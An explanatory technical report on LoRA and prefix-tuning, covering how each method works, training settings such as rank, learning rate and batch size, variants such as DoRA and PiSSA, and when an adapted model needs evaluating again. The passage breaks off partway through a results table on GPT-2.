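# LoRA and prefix-tuning: what added parameters change in a model, and when to evaluate it again

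## What fine-tuning with added parameters means

Fine-tuning means further training a model that is already trained. A developer first trains a large language model on an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months and many thousands of specialised chips. To adapt the model to a narrower job, such as summarising hospital notes, someone then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of that job. The numbers that training sets are called *parameters*. Most of them are *weights*, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. The most direct form of fine-tuning may change every parameter in the model. Fine-tuning with added parameters leaves the original ones unchanged, adds a small set of new ones, and trains only those. Researchers call this family of methods parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu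 and Liu, 2026) describes it as a standard approach to adapting large models.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), from Microsoft, introduced low-rank adaptation, and *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), from Stanford, introduced the trained prefix. A survey of methods in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists LoRA as the standard choice for language models and prefix-tuning as a niche one, so an adapter from somebody else will most likely be a LoRA.

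In this report, the *base model* is the trained model before any parameters are added, even if its developer has already fine-tuned it into a chatbot. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term only for a model that has completed only its first stage of training.) *Frozen weights* are weights that stay unchanged while the added parameters are trained. An *adapter* is any small set of added trained parameters, whether LoRA matrices or a prefix.

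### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that Hu and colleagues used for their largest tests, each vector has 12,288 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

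Most of the parameters are in *weight matrices*, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying a vector by a weight matrix gives a new vector, in which each entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million weights. A model of this kind learns through small adjustments to these numbers.

Each layer of the stack has two parts. The *attention* part moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of the current token with the key of every token so far, converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and returns the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

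$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

In the formula, $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of a key. One token *attends to* another when the second token's value gets a large share of the average. In "Marie lost her keys", the query for "her" may match the key for "Marie" well, and then information about Marie flows into the vector for "her". A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back into the form that the rest of the model uses. Later tokens can access earlier ones only through these keys and values, and prefix-tuning uses that channel.

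The *feed-forward* part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector, to four times its width in GPT-3. A simple nonlinear function then suppresses some of the entries, and a second matrix shrinks the vector back. In GPT-3, these two matrices hold about 1.2 billion weights per layer, twice as many as the four attention matrices together. Anyone training a LoRA has to decide which of the six matrices to adapt.

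### Full fine-tuning and what it costs

*Full fine-tuning* updates every weight. The trainer runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, and computes each weight's *gradient*, which indicates the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. An algorithm called an optimizer then adjusts all the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over thousands of examples.

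The first drawback of full fine-tuning is the memory it needs. Training has to hold a gradient for every weight it updates, and the most common optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight. In an example from Raschka, who writes about how language models work, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes. Adam's two averages, which software often stores at higher precision than the weights, add about 56 gigabytes. Gradients and an optional high-precision copy of the weights can add tens of gigabytes more. These figures exclude the intermediate results that training must also keep. Thinking Machines, an AI company, estimates in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that full fine-tuning takes roughly ten times as many chips as running the same model.

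Freezing weights saves memory because training doesn't have to store gradients or running averages for them. When Hu and colleagues trained a LoRA on GPT-3, memory use fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is about what GPT-3's weights take up by themselves. Speed improved less, by about 25%, because every training step still has to run the whole model forward and carry the error signal back through the frozen layers.

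Full fine-tuning also needs more storage with each added task, because it produces a complete new model each time. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred versions of GPT-3 need about 35 terabytes as full copies, but about 354 gigabytes as one shared base model plus a hundred LoRA adapters of 35 megabytes each. Running the adapted versions also takes fewer resources, since one server can keep the base model in memory and serve many adapters at once.

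Storing the hundredth variant takes almost no extra space, but evaluating it thoroughly takes as much work as evaluating the first, which is a problem for anyone who has to test the variants.

### Two training signals

Training adjusts the weights towards a goal, which is usually set in one of two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the trainer supplies inputs and the desired outputs, and each update makes those outputs more probable, token by token. A typical dataset would be question-and-answer pairs written by doctors. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests.

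Thinking Machines estimates that a supervised example provides information in proportion to its number of tokens, while a scored answer provides on the order of one bit, however long it is. When answers are thousands of tokens long, a model therefore learns about a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised training. This is one reason to expect that small adapters might have enough capacity for some kinds of training but not for others.

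Neither signal dictates which numbers may change. A trainer can combine either one with full fine-tuning or with an adapter.

### Where LoRA and a prefix act

LoRA leaves the model's original weight matrices unchanged during training and adds a correction to each chosen matrix. The correction is the product of two thin trainable matrices, and the layer adds its output to its own. It acts on every vector that passes through the layer. After training, the trainer can also add the correction into the original weights, a step known as *merging*, which produces an ordinary model with slightly different weights and no separate added parameters.

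Prefix-tuning adds trained key and value vectors to every attention layer and leaves the model's weight matrices unchanged. The vectors are placed as if they came from tokens before the user's text. Li and Liang call them "virtual tokens" because they don't correspond to real words. Their method started from the observation that context already steers a model whose weights stay fixed. For example, "Obama" becomes a likely next word after "Barack". Li and Liang used training to search for the most useful context instead of writing it by hand.

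LoRA changes what a layer computes, often including the queries and keys that determine what the layer attends to. A prefix also changes what the layer attends to, but it cannot change the matrices that turn a token into its query, key and value.

Three other techniques are easy to confuse with these two:

- **Inserted adapter layers** are small new layers that the trainer places in sequence between the existing ones. (They were the first to carry the name "adapter".) Every vector has to pass through them, which costs time: on single short inputs to a mid-sized GPT-2 model, Hu and colleagues measured delays of 21 to 30%, against none for a merged LoRA.
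- **Prompt tuning** also trains vectors that match no real word, but only at the input layer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) draws the line there: a prefix supplies trained vectors at every layer, while in prompt tuning the frozen layers compute everything above the input.
- **A text prompt** consists of real words and involves no training. In Li and Liang's preliminary trials, plain written instructions failed to get GPT-2 and another model of the time, BART, to do the tasks, and only GPT-3 managed. Current models follow written instructions routinely, which probably explains part of why prefix-tuning has stayed niche.

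The trained additions are usually small. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) put the typical share at under 1% of the model's parameters in *One Model, Many Skills*, and one of Li and Liang's prefixes had about 250,000 parameters. Small additions are customary, but the methods don't require them. Thinking Machines counts about 3 million parameters (0.04% of the model) in the smallest possible LoRA on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. At rank 256 (the *rank* is the inner dimension of the two thin matrices), the count is 700 million, or nearly 9%.

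### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Describing what an adapter might change about a model, beyond its score on the task it was trained for, requires a distinction between capabilities and propensities that test results often blur. A *capability* is something a model can do when a user prompts it well or trains it to show what it can do, while a *propensity* is something it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an AI system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the best allocation and still produce poor or unfair ones because it is biased by age or gender. More skill at scheduling would not fix those results, because they reflect a propensity.

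Suppose a tester types a one-line request to this system and gets back a rota full of clashes. The tester tries again, first asking for a list of the constraints and then letting the system run a scheduling program, and gets a rota with no clashes. The second attempt is a better guide to the system's capability, and the work of getting from the first to the second is called *elicitation*. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists common techniques, including better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a tester who skips them can badly underestimate a model.

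An adapter could change a model's capabilities, its propensities, or both. Training one on a firm's past rotas might improve the model's scheduling and also lead it to reproduce the firm's old prejudices. The two kinds of change need different tests because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out, more capability generally helps with a task, while a propensity such as caution can do damage by being too strong or too weak. The *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced models also separates the two. It lists offensive cyber skills and deception as capabilities, and discriminatory bias and a tendency to make things up as propensities.

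The same chapter names fine-tuning as a means of elicitation, so a LoRA can be the thing under test or a tool for finding out what the base model could already do. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. If a model scores higher with an adapter attached, an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the adapter added the ability or drew out one the base model already had.

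### What an evaluation covers, and for which model

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into parts. For the staffing system, the capability of interest is scheduling, and the task that stands for it might be 200 staffing problems. The system under test includes its settings and tools, and prompts present each problem to it. The evaluator decides what makes a rota good and chooses a metric, such as the share of rotas without a clash. The evaluator then compares the result with a baseline, perhaps a human planner, and uses statistical analysis to estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

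Changing any of these parts may change the number. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, concludes that a capability claim that omits how testers elicited the capability applies only to one test configuration. Even with a complete record, tests before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap".

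Carro and colleagues also ask testers to record exactly which model they tested, including whether it is the original or a fine-tuned variant. Adding an adapter changes this entry. Suppose a developer tests a base model and publishes the results. A *downstream modifier*, a party that changes a model somebody else developed, then adds under 1% more parameters and uses the modified model. On a strict reading, the published results are for a different model from the one in use. Yet nobody can repeat a full set of tests for every small adapter, and for many adapters the tests would show nothing new.

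The share of added parameters is a poor guide to whether a model needs to be evaluated again. A LoRA correction starts at zero, so a new adapter with 700 million parameters changes nothing until training begins, while a trained one with 3 million can act on every token the model processes. Whether the old test results still hold depends on how the adapter changes the model's behaviour, which people have to measure.

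## Setting up and training a LoRA adapter

How useful a LoRA adapter is depends on which matrices the trainer adapts, the rank, the learning rate and the batch size. One wrong setting can make LoRA look much weaker than it is, so anyone judging somebody else's adapter should ask for these settings along with the scores.

### The formula and the first training step

For each weight matrix $W$ that the trainer chooses to adapt, LoRA substitutes

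$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and as many columns as $W$, while $B$ has as many rows as $W$ and $r$ columns. Their product therefore has the same shape as $W$. The number $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the trainer picks in advance. Given an input vector $x$, the layer computes

$$h=Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$$

The layer multiplies $x$ by $W$ as before. It also uses $A$ to reduce $x$ to $r$ numbers and $B$ to expand them into a vector as long as the output. The layer then scales this vector and adds it to $Wx$.

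A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter adds 131,072 parameters, 0.78% as many as the original matrix has. The number of added parameters is proportional to the rank.

Earlier research had found that pretrained models can learn new tasks even when training can move their weights only within a small random subspace. Hu and colleagues guessed from this that the weight change a task requires has low rank, even though $W$ itself does not. On GPT-3, they adapted only the query and value matrices, at rank 4, so they trained about 0.01% of the parameters and each adapter took up only 35 megabytes. Trainers now tend to adapt more matrices at higher ranks, so their adapters are larger relative to the model.

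Before training, the software fills $A$ with random numbers and sets $B$ to zero. The product $BA$ is then zero, which is why an untrained adapter changes nothing. During training, only $A$ and $B$ receive gradients. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output $h$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,g\,(Ax)^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}g\,x^{\top}$$

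$B$ starts at zero, so the gradient of $A$ is also zero and the first step changes only $B$. Later steps change both matrices. If $A$ also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change.

The factor $\alpha/r$ keeps the size of the first updates from depending on the rank. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, each made from one column of $B$ and one row of $A$, and in the first step every piece grows by the same amount on average. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average. When Thinking Machines compared different ranks at the same learning rate, the early learning curves were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

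### Merging an adapter or keeping it separate

To merge an adapter, the trainer computes $W'$ once and saves it in place of $W$. Subtracting the product from $W'$ restores $W$. Hu and colleagues proposed switching tasks by subtracting one adapter and adding the next. But a merged model applies the same adapter to every request, so a server with a hundred adapters in demand would have to hold a hundred full copies of the model or make users wait while it swaps adapters.

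Unmerged adapters avoid that. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that multiplies all users' inputs by the shared $W$ in one batch, then adds the small product from each user's own adapter. The extra products take some computation, but far less than batching the shared multiplication saves. The server keeps all adapters in main memory and copies to the graphics chip only those that the current batch needs. It could serve thousands of adapters from a single chip, with up to four times the throughput that vLLM, a common serving program, achieved with adapters at the time.

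An unmerged adapter is a small file that does nothing by itself. AWS reminds customers of its model-customization service that they must also load the base model. Anyone who receives an adapter should therefore find out the exact base model and version it was made for.

The merged and unmerged forms are mathematically equivalent, but rounding makes their outputs differ slightly. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from the merged form while training the unmerged one, and had to correct for the mismatch. Testers should evaluate the form that users will get.

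### Which matrices to adapt

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP for later research. Many people copied that choice, which was probably wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines compared a rank-256 LoRA on the attention matrices (about 250 million parameters) with a rank-128 LoRA on the MLP matrices (about 240 million). The MLP version learned clearly better, and adding the attention matrices to it brought no gain.

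The pattern also held in a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. It held with a small supervised dataset and in reinforcement learning on math problems too.

Thinking Machines tentatively suggests that the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on how an update for one example changes the output for another. An adapter that leaves out the MLP would therefore not learn the way full fine-tuning does, even at the start. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, offer another reason, which is that adapters on the MLP can store more. When they trained adapters of equal size to memorise random data, those on the MLP held 1.5 times as much as those on attention in a very small model, and more than four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They note that an MLP adapter changes a token's vector directly, while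 an attention adapter has to act through averages over earlier tokens. Tuning may explain part of the fourfold gap, since the attention adapters on Qwen were sensitive to the learning rate.

Adapting every matrix is the sensible default. In Llama-type models that means seven per layer, because their MLPs have three matrices instead of two.

### Learning rate and batch size

The *learning rate* is the number by which the optimizer scales each update. Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher (9.8 times in the fitted formula). The same ratio appeared in reinforcement learning. According to the lab's *LoRA Primer*, people who switch from full fine-tuning often keep their old rate and then conclude that LoRA works poorly.

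Runs of under about 100 steps may need a multiplier nearer 15, though Thinking Machines calls the evidence anecdotal. The likely reason is that $B$ starts at zero. While $B$ is small, changes to $A$ hardly affect the output, so the adapter learns slowly at first, and a higher learning rate makes up for this.

The factor of ten depends on the rest of the setup, and nobody has fully explained it. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, varied the starting values and the scaling factor on Llama-3.2-1B. With the usual choices (random $A$, zero $B$, and the same $\alpha$ at every rank), the best learning rate barely changed with rank, but rates only slightly above it made training diverge. When they held the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ at 1, the best rate fell as the rank rose. Their theory, which simplifies the optimizer and considers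 one adapted layer at a time, predicts that the best rate halves when the rank quadruples.

The AWS documentation describes $\alpha$ as typically twice the rank. Under that rule $\alpha/r$ is always 2, so the scaling no longer corrects for rank. A trainer who raises the rank should therefore expect to lower the learning rate as well.

Chen and colleagues also swapped the starting values, making $B$ random and $A$ zero, with $\alpha/r$ at 1. The best learning rate for LoRA then matched that of full fine-tuning, so a series of LoRA runs, which take less compute, can find the rate for a full run. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms the match when only the last layer of the same small model is trained.

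*Batch size* is the number of examples used in each update. On 10,000 examples from a reasoning dataset, Thinking Machines found that larger batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and that a higher rank did not close the gap. They suspect that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than one matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the penalty may seldom matter. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing these results suggests batches of fewer than 32 examples.

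A trainer who changes the batch size should also search for the best learning rate again. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics problems. At a batch size of 16, the best rate was 0.0002 and accuracy reached 20.0%. At a batch size of 128, the same rate gave 15.9%, but a rate of about 0.0011 raised accuracy to 20.3%.

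### How much computation a training step takes

Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. Consider one matrix of $N$ by $N$ weights and one token. Full fine-tuning does three things with the matrix, each of which takes $N^2$ multiplications:

1. It multiplies the input by $W$.
2. It passes the error signal back through $W$, so that earlier layers can learn.
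3. It computes the gradient of $W$.

LoRA still needs the first two operations but skips the gradient of $W$. In exchange, it has to do all three for $A$ and for $B$, which have $Nr$ entries each. That adds $3Nr$ twice over, for a total of $2N^2+6Nr$ against $3N^2$. The ratio is

$$\frac{2N^2+6Nr}{3N^2}=\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2r}{N}$$

For $N=4{,}096$ this comes to 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. The saving disappears at a rank of about 680. The calculation leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which can be a large share of the computation when texts are long.

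The saving that Hu and colleagues measured on GPT-3, about a quarter of the time per token, comes fairly close to the calculated third.

### Choosing the rank

The adapter should have room for what the training data can teach it. Thinking Machines estimates both quantities in bits.

For the adapter's capacity they assume 2 bits per parameter, a figure from research on whole models that learned synthetic facts. Tan and colleagues later measured LoRA's capacity directly by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains exactly 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so if the adapted model predicts it better than chance, the adapter must have stored part of it. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5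 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits. Measurements on older Pythia models were lower, between 0.7 and 1.3, after fairly short training. Two bits per parameter looks like a reasonable working figure for an adapter that includes the MLP.

For supervised data, the model's loss on its first pass through the examples gives an upper bound on how much information there is to learn. The loss measures how many bits are needed to encode each token given the model's predictions, and it is usually around 1 bit per token. Ten million answer tokens therefore contain at most about 10 million bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, each unit of rank adds roughly 2.7 million parameters, enough to store about 5.5 million bits, so rank 2 would be enough. Thinking Machines Lab recommends the more cautious rule of having at least as many LoRA parameters as answer tokens, which would mean rank 4 here. The company's default rank of 32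 would cover about 87 million tokens, and a billion tokens would need a rank of around 370.

Reinforcement learning needs much less. In the policy-gradient methods that most trainers use, each update combines the direction that would make a sampled answer more likely with a number for how much better that answer scored than the average. The direction depends only on the model and the answer, so all the information from the grader is in the number. If the grader marks answers as right or wrong, this is at most about 1 bit per episode (one sampled answer with its score).

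Thinking Machines gives an example with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 sampled answers to each, for a total of 320,000 episodes. The grader provides at most one bit of information per episode, or 320,000 bits in all. A rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store about 6 million bits, almost twenty times the most the grader can provide.

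The company's experiments are consistent with the estimate. When it tuned the learning rate for each rank, even a rank-1 adapter learned as well as full fine-tuning. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists another case, in which reinforcement learning with LoRA substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9.

Morris and colleagues trained far fewer numbers. Their adapter uses a few trained numbers to mix fixed random matrices, and many layers can share the same numbers. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. If so, there was less left to learn.

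Counting bits helps rule out ranks that are far too small, but it is much less reliable for predicting how training will go.

The supervised estimate is for memorising the whole dataset, and learning a skill that carries over to new examples should take less. The capacity figure assumes very long training. In Tan and colleagues' small model, adapters had stored 14 to 34% less after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. Tan and colleagues also found that the amount stored per parameter rose with rank, while *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), which tested recall of meaningful text, reports that low ranks can store more per parameter. Both report that total capacity grows with rank.

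The limit of 1 bit per episode applies only to information from the grader. An adapter can also learn content from answers that the model samples often. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, once with supervised training and once with reinforcement learning, until both versions scored about 94%. The supervised version had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the reinforcement-learning version about 57. They then planted secret codes in the training data of another task. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits of two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none because the model hardly ever guessed a code and so almost never earned a reward for one.

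That result matters to anyone who publishes adapters trained on private records. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model can store about 10 megabytes of incompressible data.

An adapter can fail to train even when it has enough capacity for the task. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests. The model scored 40.5% before training and the same after training with a rank-1 adapter, compared with 42.5% at rank 32. They took this as evidence that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters. But rank 16 scored 43.9%, higher than rank 32, so some of the difference between ranks is probably noise. They also used the same learning rate for every rank.

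Too high a rank can do more damage. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems with one fixed recipe. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. With a larger batch size of 128, accuracy collapsed at rank 64 too.

Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, but it had searched for the best learning rate at each rank. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could change the rank at which the collapse occurs. Until someone tests that, a very high rank is a risky choice for reinforcement learning, and the capacity estimate doesn't suggest that one is needed. Hugging Face's guide recommends ranks of 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning and 256 for supervised training on datasets of the usual size.

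### QLoRA, DoRA and PiSSA

Dozens of variants modify the basic method. Three names come up often.

**QLoRA** saves memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14. The software converts the weights back to higher precision for each calculation, and the LoRA matrices stay in higher precision. Training fits the adapter to the rounded weights, so attaching it to the original weights gives a slightly different model from the one used in training.

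**DoRA** separates the length of each column of the weight matrix from its direction. A LoRA product changes the directions, and a separate set of trained numbers $m$ sets the lengths:

$$W'=m\,\frac{W+BA}{\lVert W+BA\rVert_c}$$

The double bars with the subscript $c$ stand for the length of each column.

**PiSSA** keeps LoRA's form but changes the adapter's initial values. It splits $W$ into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, puts the $r$ largest into $BA$, and freezes the remainder. The total still equals $W$ at the start, so training begins from the base model, but the adapter does not begin at zero. Attaching such an adapter to the unmodified $W$ would therefore count the largest matrices twice.

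Papers introducing these variants reported large improvements over plain LoRA, such as 37% for DoRA on commonsense questions. Lee and colleagues doubted that the comparisons were fair. They checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate, and only one had tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, searching for the best learning rate for each method. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods finished within 0.84 percentage points of one another. They also tested four of the variants, including DoRA and PiSSA, on models of up to 13 billion parameters, where the gaps stayed below about 2 points.

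The results for Gemma-3-1B show that comparing methods at a single learning rate can mislead. At a rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, PiSSA scored 13.7% and LoRA 9.1%, so PiSSA appeared to be about 50% better. At 0.0006, LoRA led by 20.5% to 19.1%. With each method at its best rate, PiSSA scored 20.7% and LoRA 20.5%. PiSSA needs smaller steps because it starts where the loss curves much more sharply, and a low rate that suits it leaves LoRA undertrained.

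This is strong evidence that plain LoRA is good enough for supervised training of models of that size. It doesn't cover larger models, and variants may still differ in other ways, such as how much of the base model's knowledge they preserve.

It is less clear whether DoRA is better for reinforcement learning. In Yin and colleagues' tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DoRA averaged 46.6%, compared with 42.5% for LoRA and 44.9% for full fine-tuning, and they advised readers to stop using plain LoRA. But on a 7-billion-parameter model, DoRA's lead over LoRA shrank to 0.2 points. In one run by Kazakov and Javat, DoRA scored 84.0% and full fine-tuning 77.3%, but over three runs the averages were 74.4% and 73.2%, with a spread of 8 to 11 points between runs.

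PiSSA collapsed to 0.2% in Yin and colleagues' tests. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) also reports that PiSSA fails in reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues blame a conflict between the large pieces that PiSSA trains and the smaller ones that reinforcement learning tends to change. But they gave every method the same learning rate, and PiSSA's need for smaller steps might explain some of the failure. Either way, plain LoRA is the safer starting point, and trying several learning rates would probably help more than trying several LoRA variants.

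### What the loss curve reveals

Many of these mistakes show up in the loss curve, some of them before the first update. Plain LoRA starts with $BA$ at zero, so the initial loss should equal the base model's loss on the same text. If it differs, something is wrong with the setup, perhaps the base model, the prompt format or the starting values.

The trainer can use the next few steps to check the scaling factor. With $\alpha$ fixed and the usual division by $r$, two runs that differ only in rank should have nearly identical training curves at first. If the curves separate immediately, the software is probably not scaling the adapter as the trainer intended.

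A learning rate that is far too high is easy to spot, because the loss jumps or never settles. The gap between a rate that works and one that fails can be small. In Lee and colleagues' Gemma runs at a batch size of 64, LoRA scored 19.8% at a rate of 0.0011, 13.3% at 0.002 and 1.5% at 0.0036. A rate that is too low is harder to spot, because the loss still falls smoothly but ends too high. One run isn't enough to detect this, so the trainer has to try several rates and check that those above and below the best one give worse results.

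An adapter whose rank is too low starts to fall behind partway through training. In Thinking Machines' supervised runs, the loss of full fine-tuning and of high-rank LoRA fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed the same line at first and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. An adapter on the attention matrices alone lags even when the dataset is tiny. If the batch is too large, LoRA's loss stays above that of full fine-tuning throughout training, and raising the rank doesn't lower it.

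For reinforcement learning, the plot to check is average reward, mainly to see whether a poor run is improving slowly or never started improving. Kazakov and Javat saw both at a batch size of 256, which allowed only 168 updates. Their rank-8 adapter was still improving steadily when training stopped, so more steps might have helped it. Ranks 64 and above stayed near the floor throughout. One possible cause of a flat start is that every sampled answer to a problem gets the same score, which provides no signal for favoring one answer over another. In that case, easier problems or a base model that sometimes succeeds would help more than a different rank.

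An early rise in reward doesn't guarantee that training will succeed either. In Yin and colleagues' tests, MiLoRA, a relative of PiSSA that starts from the smallest pieces of the matrix, improved at first and then broke down. The size of the gradients and the drift of the model's output probabilities from their starting values are worth recording. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* reports that both were much larger for PiSSA and MiLoRA than for plain LoRA throughout training.

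In supervised training, the loss on the training examples falls whether the adapter is learning the task or memorising the answers. To tell these apart, the trainer has to set aside some examples before training and track the loss on those too.

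## Setting up and training a prefix

Training a prefix involves fewer decisions than training a LoRA. The trainer mainly chooses the number of positions in the prefix and their starting values. It is harder to know what a model can learn from a prefix, because a prefix's effect on attention has a limit that LoRA doesn't share. Researchers disagree about how much that limit matters in large models.

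### What training changes

Each layer takes the key and value for a prefix position from a table of trained numbers, because the position has no token to compute them from. The table has one row per position, and each row holds a key and a value for every layer.

Training uses ordinary supervised examples. The error signal travels back through the frozen layers to the table, and the optimizer updates only the table. A pass through 22,000 examples took Li and Liang about 0.2 hours, compared with 0.3 for full fine-tuning.

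GPT-2 medium, one of the models they used, has 24 layers, and each key and each value has 1,024 numbers. A prefix of five positions therefore has

$$5\times 24\times 2\times 1{,}024=245{,}760$$

parameters, or about 0.07% of the model's 345 million. At 16 bits per number, it fits in half a megabyte.

Updating the table directly made training unstable, and the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values. Li and Liang instead trained a smaller table, with 512 numbers per position, together with a feed-forward network that expanded each row into the 49,152 numbers a position needs. After training, they saved the network's output as the prefix and discarded the network and the smaller table. A single matrix that expands 512 numbers into 49,152 holds about 25 million weights, a hundred times as many as the finished prefix, so training a prefix can take much more memory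 than the size of its file suggests.

Unlike a LoRA update, a prefix can't be merged into the model's weights, because later tokens attend to its keys and values at every step. It stays in a separate file and fits only a model with the same number of layers and key size. Leaving it out restores the base model exactly.

In 2021 this separateness gave prefixes an advantage, because requests from users with different prefixes could share a batch. Each request began with different vectors. Servers like the one Sheng and colleagues built have since made this possible for LoRA too.

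### Length, starting values and position

In Li and Liang's experiments, scores rose with prefix length up to about 10 positions for describing tables and about 200 for summarising news articles, then dipped slightly. Longer prefixes fitted the training examples better but did worse on new ones, a sign of overfitting. The best length evidently depends on the task, so a trainer should try several lengths and compare them on examples kept out of training.

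Extra positions hardly slowed the model in their tests, but they take up memory and leave less context for the user's text. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a prefix needs as much memory as a text prompt of the same length. A 200-position prefix would take about a fifth of GPT-2's 1,024-token context, but less than 0.2% of a 128,000-token context.

With few training examples, starting the prefix from random values led to low and erratic scores. Starting from the keys and values the frozen model computed for real words worked much better. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", did slightly better than unrelated words, such as "elephant", but both did better than random values.

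Unlike a new LoRA, a prefix copied from real words affects the model from the start, because it acts as a short text prompt. A trainer should therefore check the setup by comparing the initial loss with the base model's loss when it is given the same words.

Li and Liang also tried putting the trained vectors in other places. When the model wrote restaurant descriptions, the standard prefix scored 69.7 BLEU, a measure of how many phrases the output shares with reference texts. Vectors placed between the input and the answer scored at most 67.9, probably because they can influence only the answer, while a prefix also changes how the model processes the input. Training vectors only at the input layer, as in prompt tuning, gave at most 62.2.

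### Results on GPT-2 and BART

In the table tasks, the model turned entries such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into a sentence. Li and Liang scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures a summary's overlap with a reference summary by the longest sequence of words they share.

| Task | Model | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions | GPT-2 medium | BLEU | 68.2 | 69.7 |
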